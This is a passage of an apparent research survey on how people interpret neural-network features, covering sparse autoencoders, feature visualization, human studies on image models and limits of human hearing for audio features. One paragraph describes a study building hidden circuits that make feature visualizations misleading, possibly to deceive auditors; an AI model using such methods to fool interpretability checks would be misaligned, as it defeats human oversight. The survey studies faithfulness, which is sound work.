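# Human perceptual limits in interpreting the non-visual features of AI models

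## What is a model feature, and how does a person come to understand one?

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of it studies *features*, which are directions or units in the network's internal activity that respond to some pattern in the input, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a legal phrase. Features form during training and have no labels, so a researcher who wants to know what one represents usually looks at the images or reads the passages that activate it most. This method suits image and text models, but other models work in modalities (kinds of input or output) such as sound, robot actions, sensor signals and protein sequences, where a person may not be able to understand the examples at a glance.

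### Activations, neurons and superposition

A network turns its input into lists of numbers, one list per layer. Each number is the activation of one unit, or neuron, and the list marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. In the simplest case, a feature is a single neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found ones that respond to curves, dog heads and wheels. They also found a car neuron whose incoming connections strengthen its response to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. More generally, a feature is a direction in the layer's space, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons.

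A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it "polysemantic". One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues, who use this term, found no subtle resemblance among the three. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, so a person can't interpret it.

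The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented more than two, at angles that made them interfere slightly. This interference adds little error if features seldom occur together. Superposition also occurs in InceptionV1, a full-sized network, where the layer after the car neuron spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly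 respond to dogs.

Researchers have not settled on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions without firmly committing to any. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of a satisfying formal definition among the field's largest gaps.

### Sparse autoencoders, with three numbers

If features are directions that overlap across neurons, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that re-expresses a model's activity as a few active features out of a large learned set. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to language models in this form:

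c = ReLU(Mx + b)  and  x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is the model's activity and each row of M is one feature direction of length one. The list c holds the features' activations, ReLU sets negative values to zero, b is a learned offset, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the sparsity penalty, and α sets its weight.

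Suppose a layer has three neurons and the model uses them for four patterns. Red surfaces activate neuron 1, cat faces neuron 2 and grass neuron 3. Wheels activate neurons 1 and 2 together in the ratio 3 to 4, which as a direction of length one is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Neuron 2 is therefore polysemantic. If a picture produces the activity (3, 4, 0), an SAE that has all four directions could rebuild it exactly as either 3 units of red plus 4 of cat face, or 5 units of wheel. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for red plus cat face and 0.5 for the wheel, so training favors the wheel. The wheel is the better guess if that mix of red and cat face is rare, but the SAE would also represent a picture of a cat's face and a red cushion in those proportions as a wheel.

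The penalty also pushes the strengths below their correct values. Lowering the wheel's activation from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so training favors the slightly wrong value. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call this shrinkage and avoid it by applying the penalty only to the choice of which features are active. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a penalty that counts active features instead of summing their strengths. The count is one for the wheel and two for the red cat, however strong the features are. Their SAEs for the Qwen3 language models have about 16,000 or 65,000 features each, with a target of 80 or 160 active at once. A person who studied each feature in one of the larger SAEs for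 one minute would need more than a thousand hours to cover one location in one layer.

SAEs have known faults. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activity inside GPT-4 with a reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features, and the model's performance fell to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Sparsity also does not guarantee that a feature will make sense to a person. For example, an SAE may learn a feature for words beginning with "e" that skips "elephant", because "elephant" has its own feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes SAEs as a valuable tool, but Anthropic has also trained its model Claude to translate internal activity directly into readable text.

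### Three ways to render a feature

An SAE produces numbered directions. For a person to understand one of them, such as number 17,204, someone must *render* it, which means turning it into something people can see, hear or read. Researchers have three standard ways to do this.

**Activating examples** are dataset items that strongly activate a feature. A researcher runs the dataset through the model, records the feature's activation on every item and displays the items with the highest activations, commonly the top nine images, according to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019). These examples have the advantage of being real inputs, but they don't show which part of the input caused the activation. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates the feature, the bird or the branch could be responsible. The feature may also respond to several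 kinds of thing, even if all nine images show only one of them.

**Feature visualization** synthesizes an image instead. The aim is to find the input x that maximizes

a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the feature's activation and R(x) is a penalty on unnatural inputs. The procedure starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter this quantity, changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without R the result is usually useless. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" and that looks to a person like fine-grained static. Penalties on differences between neighboring pixels help, as does jittering or rotating the image between steps.

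According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), optimizing an image to activate a feature separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it, which examples alone do not do. The penalty used to keep the image realistic limits how clean this separation is. A strong penalty, such as a second network trained to produce realistic pictures, gives the most lifelike images but makes it unclear which parts came from the model under study and which from the second network. Newer methods such as *VITAL* (2025) produce more natural-looking images and did better in a user study, but still struggle with complex spatial arrangements.

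**Relevance maps** score each part of a particular input by how much it contributed to a model's output or to a feature's activation, a(x). In many methods, the scores add up to the difference between the activation on the input and on a reference, such as a black or blurred image. The scores depend on which reference is chosen, and on several other choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

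A map also shows which parts of an image mattered without showing what about them mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a map that highlights a woodpecker's black eye and red stripe but doesn't show whether the color or the shape was relevant. The paper's solution is to compute the map for one unit at a time and use it to mask that unit's example images, so that only the relevant patch of each remains. If every patch is red, the obvious guess is that the unit responds to color.

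None of this ensures *faithfulness*, which means that an explanation accurately reflects what the model computes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a faithful map to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others, and warns that people cannot tell whether a map does this by looking at it. A map can be wrong even when it highlights the object closely, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that one that misses the object may be right if the model relied on the background.

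### Five steps, followed through with a wheel

Sharkey and colleagues divide the study of a network into decomposing it, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. Splitting the last two steps into five helps show where a person gets stuck. The five are rendering the feature, perceiving the rendering, comparing several renderings, describing what they share, and testing the description on new inputs.

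A researcher studying a wheel feature in an image model might look at nine images that activate it, including a bicycle, a tractor, a bus cut off at the axle and a pram in a living room. Perceiving them takes a second or two, and the researcher can compare them by looking from one to another. Most of the pictures contain a road, but the one with the pram does not, so the researcher can rule out roads. Masking the images with a relevance map would leave little except the wheels. The researcher can then describe the feature in one word, which a colleague will understand in the same way.

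The word a person chooses for a feature is still a guess. If "wheel" is right, a wheelbarrow should activate the feature and a sliced pizza should not. If the pizza does, "wheel" is too narrow, and "disk with lines running to the center" may be closer. To test their account of curve neurons, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves in many orientations, and rotated natural examples until one neuron stopped responding and its neighbor started. They also set the connections of a replacement neuron by hand. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to pick which of two new images activated a feature.

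Descriptions of features need testing because plausible ones are easy to produce. *Feature Visualization* notes that even random directions in a network often look meaningful, though less often than neurons do. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe SAE features and then predict their activations from the descriptions alone. The description "Actions performed by a subject or object" sounds reasonable, but the predictions based on it had a correlation of −0.11 with the real activations, compared with 0.55 for a description about the letter "W".

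### The same steps for a sound and a joint

A feature in an audio model might respond to half a second of scraping instead of a wheel, and one in a robot controller might respond when the wrist slows toward the end of a turn.

The scrape can be played to a listener, but someone must decide how much of the surrounding sound to include. The half-second may be unrecognizable alone, but with two seconds on either side, the listener may attend to the footsteps before it. This is the same problem as with the bird and the branch. Synthesizing a sound requires a different penalty from the one used for images, because smoothing a waveform removes high frequencies whether they are noise or part of the sound. Relevance maps are easier to adapt, since silencing the low-scoring parts of a recording lets a listener hear the rest. The wrist movement can be shown in at least three ways, as a plot of the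 wrist's angle, an animation of the arm, or a video of the robot at work. The video also shows a cup and a table, which will tempt people to describe the task. Choosing a reference for the wrist's relevance map is also awkward, because a motionless arm is still in some posture, whereas silence is a natural zero for sound.

The person must next perceive what the feature responds to. A brief sound such as a scrape can end before a listener has decided what to listen for. Replaying it helps, but slowing it down in the simplest way also lowers the pitch, so the listener hears a different sound. When a wrist moves, a change of speed lasting a tenth of a second may be obvious on a plot but invisible on video.

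Sound seems most limiting when a person has to compare examples. Playing nine half-second clips once takes four and a half seconds, and the listener has to remember the first while hearing the other eight. Hearing every pair back to back takes 72 playings, two for each of the 36 pairs. A viewer can look at plots of wrist movement side by side, like photographs, but must then translate each curve back into a movement.

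People also lack precise words for many sounds and movements. "Scrape" covers many sounds, and listeners may name a likely source ("a chair") when the model's pattern is purely acoustic. "The wrist slows in the last third of the turn" is accurate, but it takes a whole sentence, and two observers could easily word it differently. The lack of words also makes testing harder. A search for "wheelbarrow" finds new pictures in seconds, but researchers have to record or synthesize a scrape with one property altered. Producing a new wrist movement requires a robot or a simulator, and altering the movement also changes where the hand ends up and everything that follows.

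### What images offer, and a hypothesis that could fail

Images make understanding a feature look easier than it is. A person can see many images at once, and Borowski and colleagues found that nine reference images tended to help more than one. The person can also look at them for as long as they like and point to or mask a region, and most of what images show has a name.

These advantages have limits even for images. The static that a classifier labels "bell pepper" stays on the screen indefinitely, but nobody can read it. Olah and colleagues were at first baffled by neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. The pattern was visible, but it had no name until they called these neurons "high-low frequency detectors". The advantages also extend beyond images. A spectrogram, which plots sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other and intensity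 as brightness, stays in view and allows pointing, but most people have no names for the shapes in it.

The hypothesis to test is that people fail to understand non-visual features mainly because they cannot distinguish, compare or remember the renderings well enough, even when the feature is coherent and the rendering is faithful. If so, their mistakes about features should follow the same pattern as their mistakes in simple listening and memory tasks with the same stimuli, and should become rarer when the task relies less on memory.

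The claim that perception is what keeps people from understanding a feature could easily be false. If the obstacle is vocabulary, people will sort new examples correctly but be unable to say how. If the obstacle is the feature itself, because it mixes unrelated patterns or matches no human concept, sharper senses will not help. The display is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from perception, since a good picture of a sound lets people use their eyes instead of their ears. If people understood the feature from the picture, that would show that hearing had limited them when it was presented as sound, and would count against any claim that the feature is beyond human perception altogether.

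## How well do people read the features of image models?

A score for how well people understand the features of an audio model means little without a comparable score for image models. Since 2020, several groups have measured how well people understand image models' features, using methods from psychophysics, the measurement of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. People do very well on the easiest tests but much worse on slightly harder ones, and some of their success on the easy tests comes from how those tests are designed.

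### Picking the image that activates a unit

Borowski and colleagues designed a task in which one side of the screen shows the nine images that activate a unit most strongly and the other side shows the nine that activate it least. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each extreme, and the participant picks the one that activates the unit strongly. This is a two-alternative forced choice, so someone who guesses will be right half the time. Each unit is a channel of InceptionV1. A channel applies one learned filter across the whole image, and its activation is the average over all positions.

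Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as examples and 82% with feature visualizations. Without examples, they were close to chance. When they were right, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a simple baseline for the synthetic images.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of examples. Participants answered correctly 73% of the time when shown a single strongly activating photograph and 65% of the time when shown a single synthetic image. Those who knew how such networks work did no better than those who didn't, so the task seems to depend more on ordinary vision than on expertise.

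The 92% is closer to an upper limit than to what a researcher should expect in practice. Borowski and colleagues wanted to estimate the most that such examples could help, so they took the new photographs from the extremes of each unit's activation.

### Predicting what a change will do

A person can pick the photograph that strongly activates a unit without knowing whether the bird or the branch in it matters. Feature visualization is supposed to show which part matters, and Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different spot. One square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to say which copy activated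 the unit more.

Five groups of 50 online participants saw different examples: feature visualizations, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or none. The group with no examples scored 60%, and the other four scored 66% or 67%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. A person who ignored the examples and always chose the copy that showed more of the main object would have scored about 63%.

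Examples of any kind raised accuracy by about seven points, and feature visualizations were no better than other examples at showing what caused a feature to activate. However, the squares were all the same size, so they could cover the important part of an image only roughly. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two copies of an image differed more in activation, so a more precise intervention might show a larger benefit.

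Synthetic images have improved since then. *VITAL* adjusts an image until the activity it produces inside the network resembles the activity that real photographs produce. In a small study, 42 people used either these images or those from two older methods to predict how changes such as occlusions affect nine units inside ResNet-50, another image classifier. They were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, compared with 88.9% and 87.3% for the older methods. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, in which case VITAL led the next-best method by eight answers. The method that scored 87.3% scored only 67% in 2021, so the newer test was probably much easier. For the same reason, comparing VITAL's 95.2% with the 92% for photographs does not show that synthetic images have caught up.

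### Bigger models and slightly harder images

Larger models might be easier to read, because they have more units and so less need for superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by running the forced-choice task on nine models, ranging from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of the answers passed the quality checks.

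Larger models were not meaningfully easier to interpret. People scored about 80% across the models when the examples were photographs. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs were slightly harder. People also scored higher with photographs than with feature visualizations in every model tested with both.

The 80% accuracy depends heavily on the choice of test images. The standard task uses the most and least activating images in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For two of the models, the researchers made the task harder by drawing the strongly activating image from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so it still activated the unit more than almost all others. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs, and fell nearly to chance when they were feature visualizations. With photographs,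 it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The examples had stayed the same, so people had learned to recognize a unit's most extreme cases without learning much about how it responds to other images.

The milder activations could come from a different pattern, which the examples don't show. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a unit that mixes several patterns could also produce a smooth curve.

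### When the picture itself misleads

A person can read a feature visualization correctly and still be wrong about the unit, because the picture may not show how the unit handles real images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a donut. The unit sits at the end of a small circuit containing a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy. The circuit passes on the signal from a feather unit if the image is a photograph, and from a donut unit if it is synthetic. The optimization that generates the visualization never produces anything like a photograph, so only the donut unit affects the result.

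Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the model's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Using another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce almost the same picture without reducing the model's accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to deceive an outside auditor, but ordinary networks aren't deliberately designed to mislead.

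Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity that photographs and visualizations of the same class produce in each layer of an ordinary network, InceptionV1. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of cats would score 1, and a photograph of a cat and one of something unrelated would score 0. Visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images. That may be too strong, because a line drawing of a cat would probably also score low in layers that respond to texture, and a person could still learn from it what the unit is for. But the mismatch extends to layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should produce activity similar to a photograph's.

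Geirhos and colleagues' last argument is a mathematical one, that knowing where a function is highest reveals almost nothing about its values elsewhere. Suppose that two units both reach their maximum activation of 1 on the same picture of a wheel and their minimum of 0 on the same blank image. Their visualizations would be identical, even though a wheelbarrow could activate one unit at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the extremes doesn't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

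The proof rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that the pictures are useless, and people reached 82% accuracy with them. The proof is consistent with the sharp drop in accuracy on less extreme images, and the same reasoning applies to a set of nine top photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form ideas about a unit, not to confirm them, and always combining it with real examples.

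### Scoring above chance without seeing the feature

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) exposed another weakness of the forced-choice task with a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the images that activate a unit least, but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000. Those images reveal little or nothing about what the unit responds to, so participants should have scored 50%. But they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials). ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, a type of model that cuts an image into patches and processes them together.

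Participants probably chose by elimination. If the least activating images all show corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the other must be the answer. Borowski and colleagues couldn't have seen this effect in their condition without examples, because it left out the least activating images too.

In the nine-model study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ResNet-50's chance baseline was more than six points higher. Subtracting each model's baseline reverses the ranking, with ResNet-50 23 points above chance and ViT-B/32 about 27. Another common method divides each gain by the largest gain possible from that baseline, since a high baseline leaves less to gain. This gives roughly 57% for both models, so ResNet-50's lead disappears under either method.

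### Where is the feature, and what is it?

To avoid the problem, Colin and colleagues dropped the pair of choices and tested people in two other ways. They compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned to classify labeled images. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, are "foundation models", which are trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. The researchers trained an SAE on each model's final representation. For each of 559 photographs, they tested the three features that contributed most to classifying it, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. They analyzed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

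For each feature, participants saw a feature visualization, nine activating photographs and a relevance map for each photograph, all shown together. In the "where" task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the "what" task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

A relevance map of the new photograph determines the score for a click. Let p be the fraction of pixels in the map with values no higher than the one at the click, and let m be the same fraction for the map's mean value. The score s is

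s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)  if p is at least m

s = 0.5 × p / m  if p is below m

Suppose the mean is at percentile 0.6 and the click at percentile 0.9. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875. A click at percentile 0.3 would score 0.25. If a few pixels hold most of the relevance, the mean might be at percentile 0.9, and a click at 0.9 would score only 0.5. A click therefore has to be more precise to get the same score when a feature is concentrated in a small area.

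A score of 0.5, which Colin and colleagues describe as chance, is the score for clicking on a pixel of average relevance. A random click lands on a pixel of below-average relevance with probability m. Such clicks score 0.25 on average and the others score 0.75, so random clicking instead earns 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.45 in the first example and 0.30 for the concentrated map. People also don't click at random. In the occlusion study, attending to the main object was enough for 63%, and the same habit could raise scores here.

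The "what" task has two measures, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the most relevant patches of the nine photographs, as measured by a CLIP model. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with an average of 0.19 for mismatched descriptions and images. Agreement is the similarity between people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a language model. The table gives each model's median, on a scale of 0 to 100 for "where", and the average confidence.

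| Model | Where | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models of its size on both tasks. Its lead on clicks is less secure than it looks in the table, because it depends on the method that produced the relevance maps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against maps from a different method, ViT-B fell to 73.8, barely ahead of DINOv3 at 72.4 and CLIP at 72.2. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed at the bottom. The plausibility result held up better, since ViT-B also beat the four foundation models under each of six other scoring models.

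Confidence was misleading. Participants felt surest about the features of DINOv2, which came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility.

### What made features easier to read

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and how well a model classifies images, outlines objects or groups the parts of an object together. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to show that. A correlation across six models must be stronger than about ±0.8 to be significant, and the correlation between outlining objects and plausibility was −0.77, which is consistent with a trade-off. The nine-model study supports the conclusion better, since it found no link between accuracy and interpretability when people had photographs as examples. With feature visualizations, however, the more accurate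 models tended to be harder to interpret.

The best predictor was locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is confined to a small part of the image. Across the six models, it correlated at 0.91 with click scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. People can point at and name what is in a small active area, but when the activity is diffuse they have to guess what several regions share. However, the relevance maps that define locality also determine the click scores and which patches are used for plausibility, so the measures aren't independent. Agreement is scored without the maps, and its correlation with locality is the weakest of the three. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar link among individual units and found none. The difference may be due to their studying units instead of SAE features, or locality may predict which models people understand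 better but not which features within a model.

The other predictor was whether a model groups things into the same broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more similar to a spider than to grass. On one set of human judgments, this correlated with all three measures at about 0.85. On a second set, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement with people about fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not predict any of the measures. If this holds for more models, it suggests that how well people read image features depends mostly on whether a feature matches a concept they already have, and much less on whether they can see it clearly.

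### What a fair comparison with sound would need

Such a comparison still needs human participants. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard automatic measures of an image SAE's interpretability mostly don't agree with one another. An image-similarity measure from *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) matched people's choices well only in a network's earlier layers.

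The 92% score from 2020 is a poor benchmark for sound. If listeners scored 75% on a forced choice between two recordings, the gap could come from hearing, from less extreme test items or from fewer opportunities to answer by elimination. Researchers would have to measure chance performance separately for images and sounds, by giving some participants uninformative examples. They would also have to draw test items from the whole range of activations, because success at the extremes is weak evidence of success elsewhere in the range.

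The features have to be comparable as well. Researchers could train the same kind of SAE on both models and choose the features that contribute most to each model's output on ordinary inputs. They should also match the features' locality, which for sound would mean the share of a recording during which a feature is active. Otherwise a focused image feature, such as a wheel, might be compared with an audio feature spread over ten seconds, and people would do worse on the audio feature however well they hear.

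The "where" task adapts quite easily to audio. A listener marks a moment in a recording instead of a point in an image, and the same formula scores the answer using slices of time instead of pixels. Listeners would need to be able to replay the recording and adjust the mark, or the score would partly measure their reaction time. The "what" task is harder to adapt, because scoring plausibility requires a model that matches descriptions to sounds as well as CLIP matches descriptions to images. Measuring agreement between listeners avoids the need for such a model but still depends on their vocabulary, so participants should also sort new examples without describing them.

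Presentation is the hardest thing to match, because people can keep looking at a photograph but have to remember a recording. Researchers could make the image task more like listening by showing each photograph only once, for as long as a recording lasts. If scores for images then fell to the level for sounds, the burden on memory would be enough to explain the gap. If they stayed high, the gap would have to come from something else, such as hearing, vocabulary or the audio features themselves.

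## What can listeners reliably tell apart, compare and remember?

In psychology experiments, listeners can hear very small differences between two sounds played one after the other. They are much worse at naming a sound heard alone, and they lose the detail of long noisy sounds. After longer delays, they usually remember sounds less well than pictures.

### Pitch, loudness and timbre

*Pitch* is how high or low a sound seems. It depends mostly on the frequency of the vibration, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. *Loudness* is how strong a sound seems, and depends mostly on its intensity. *Timbre* covers most other qualities of a sound, such as those that distinguish a violin from a flute playing the same note equally loudly. It depends on how much energy the sound has at each frequency, and on how the sound starts, changes and fades.

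Pitch and loudness each vary along a single scale, whereas timbre varies in several ways at once, and few everyday words describe it beyond ones such as "bright" and "rough". A scrape has little definite pitch, so a listener comparing several scrapes has to rely largely on timbre.

### Telling two tones apart and naming one

People are far better at telling apart two stimuli presented close together (discrimination) than at naming a single stimulus with no other present for comparison (absolute identification).

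In *Achilles' Ear?* (Bigelow and Poremba, 2014), listeners could tell a 1000 Hz tone from a 1018 Hz tone about 90% of the time when the tones were one second apart. This 1.8% difference is less than a third of the step between neighboring piano keys. If the same percentage applied at other frequencies, an octave would contain about 39 such steps.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Irwin Pollack played listeners tones one at a time from a fixed set and asked them to identify each one. They never confused the tones in sets of two or three and rarely did in sets of four. They often made mistakes with five or more tones, and made many with 14.

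To compare sets of different sizes, psychologists calculate how much the answers reveal about the tones, in bits:

T = H(S) − H(S|R)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the tone before the listener answers, which is log₂N bits for N equally likely tones. H(S|R) is the uncertainty that remains after the answer. A listener who identifies four tones perfectly transmits 2 − 0 = 2 bits. A listener who can always narrow eight tones down to two, but no further, also transmits 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

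As Pollack added tones to the set, his listeners transmitted more information, but only up to about 2.5 bits. Psychologists call this limit the *channel capacity*. It is equivalent to naming about six tones without error (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7), however many are in the set. With 14 tones, H(S) is 3.8 bits, so about 1.3 bits of uncertainty remained, as if the listener were still choosing between two or three tones.

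The limit on how many tones listeners can name probably arises after the ear receives a sound, when the listener matches it to a remembered scale. The limit is not caused by the tones being too close together for the ear to distinguish. Changing the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 made little difference, and listeners who can name five high tones in one session and five low tones in another cannot name all ten when the sets are combined. A few people with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 pitches, or nearly 6 bits, although their ears presumably receive the same sounds as everyone else's.

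People also have trouble naming what they see when it varies along a single scale. Their answers convey about 2.2 bits of information about the size of a square, 2.3 about brightness and 3.1 about hue. They do best with the position of a pointer along a line, at 3.2 to 3.9 bits, or roughly 10 to 15 positions. This favors plots, which show values as positions, over schemes that map data to pitch.

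Suppose an audio feature responds to hums between 1000 and 1050 Hz but not to one at 1100 Hz. A researcher who heard the 1100 Hz hum right after one of the lower hums would easily notice the difference. But if they heard it alone the next day, they would probably mistake it for another example of the same hum and describe the feature too broadly.

### What several dimensions add

Most sounds differ in more than pitch. Listeners' judgments carry 2.5 bits of information about pitch and 2.3 about loudness when each is judged alone. If the two judgments were independent, together they would carry 4.8 bits, enough to identify about 28 tones. When Pollack asked listeners to judge both at once, he measured 3.1 bits, enough for eight or nine tones. Adding loudness therefore contributed only 0.6 bits.

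Pollack and Ficks then varied six properties of a tone: frequency, intensity, duration, location, how often it was interrupted, and what fraction of the time it was on. Five values for each property gave 15,625 possible sounds. Listeners rated all six properties, and their ratings conveyed 7.2 bits of information, equivalent to naming about 150 sounds without error. This is an average of only 1.2 bits per property, slightly more than the 1 bit needed to tell "high" from "low". In another test, with eight properties that each had two values, listeners' ratings conveyed 6.9 of a possible 8 bits.

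People can roughly judge many properties of a sound at once, which helps explain how they recognize so many voices, animals and machines even though they can name only six pitches. They should therefore find it easier to recognize a feature that responds to a rough combination of properties, such as short, low, loud clicks, than one that depends on the exact value of a single property.

### Sounds that hide or split one another

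One sound can make another harder to hear, an effect called *masking*. It is strongest when the two are close in frequency, because they then stimulate overlapping parts of the inner ear. A loud hum can make a faint hum at a nearby frequency inaudible. MP3 compression therefore stores masked parts of a recording less precisely or leaves them out.

An audio model does not share the limits of human hearing, so a component of a recording that people cannot hear under a louder sound may still affect the model's activations. Replaying the recording would not help a listener hear it. A researcher could make the component audible by filtering out the louder sound, but would first need a relevance map or some other method to locate it. This limit lies in hearing itself, whereas most difficulties with naming and comparing sounds arise after the listener has heard them.

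Listeners also group sounds into *streams*, each of which seems to come from a single source. High and low tones that alternate slowly sound like one melody. If they alternate much faster, the melody splits into a high stream and a low one, and listeners find it hard to say how the two fit together in time. Streams let people follow one voice at a party. But because listeners treat sounds in different streams as separate events, they would find it harder to notice a feature that responds to a relation between two sources, such as a click that comes a fifth of a second after a voice stops.

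### Changes that listeners miss

People often fail to notice when a sound in a scene changes, which psychologists call *change deafness*. Eramudugolla and colleagues (2005) played a five-second mixture of everyday sounds, then a burst of noise, then a second mixture. On some trials a sound had disappeared or two had swapped locations. When the mixture had eight sounds, listeners missed nearly half of these changes. When they were given a word beforehand naming the sound that might change, they detected almost all of them.

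It is unclear whether listeners miss changes because they fail to take in the sounds or because they fail to compare them. When Gregg and Samuel (2008) replaced one sound with another, listeners missed 53% of the changes but got only 28% of the questions about which sounds had been present wrong, so they seemed to have heard more than they could compare. But when McAnally and colleagues (2010) removed a sound instead, listeners who noticed a change could nearly always say which sound was missing, and those who didn't notice could only guess.

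The type of change also matters. Gregg and Samuel found in 2009 that listeners missed a change from a large dog's bark to a small dog's more often than a change from a bark to a piano tune, even when the acoustic differences were equally large. A model could have separate features for the two barks, but a person comparing examples of them might not notice the difference.

None of this is unique to hearing. In one experiment, about two-thirds of people did not notice that the person they were talking to had been replaced during a brief interruption. The benefit of a cue matters more for interpretability, because a proposed description of a feature tells the listener what to listen for. People may therefore be better at checking a description against new sounds than at writing one from scratch.

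### What listeners keep from a long noise

Rain, fire and applause are *sound textures*, made up of many similar, overlapping events. In *Summary statistics in auditory perception*, McDermott, Schemitsch and Simoncelli (2013) tested whether people remember the individual events or only averages over time, such as how strong each frequency band is, how much it fluctuates and which bands rise and fall together. The researchers adjusted random noise until its averages matched those of a real recording. By starting from different noise, they could make several versions of the same rain with different drops.

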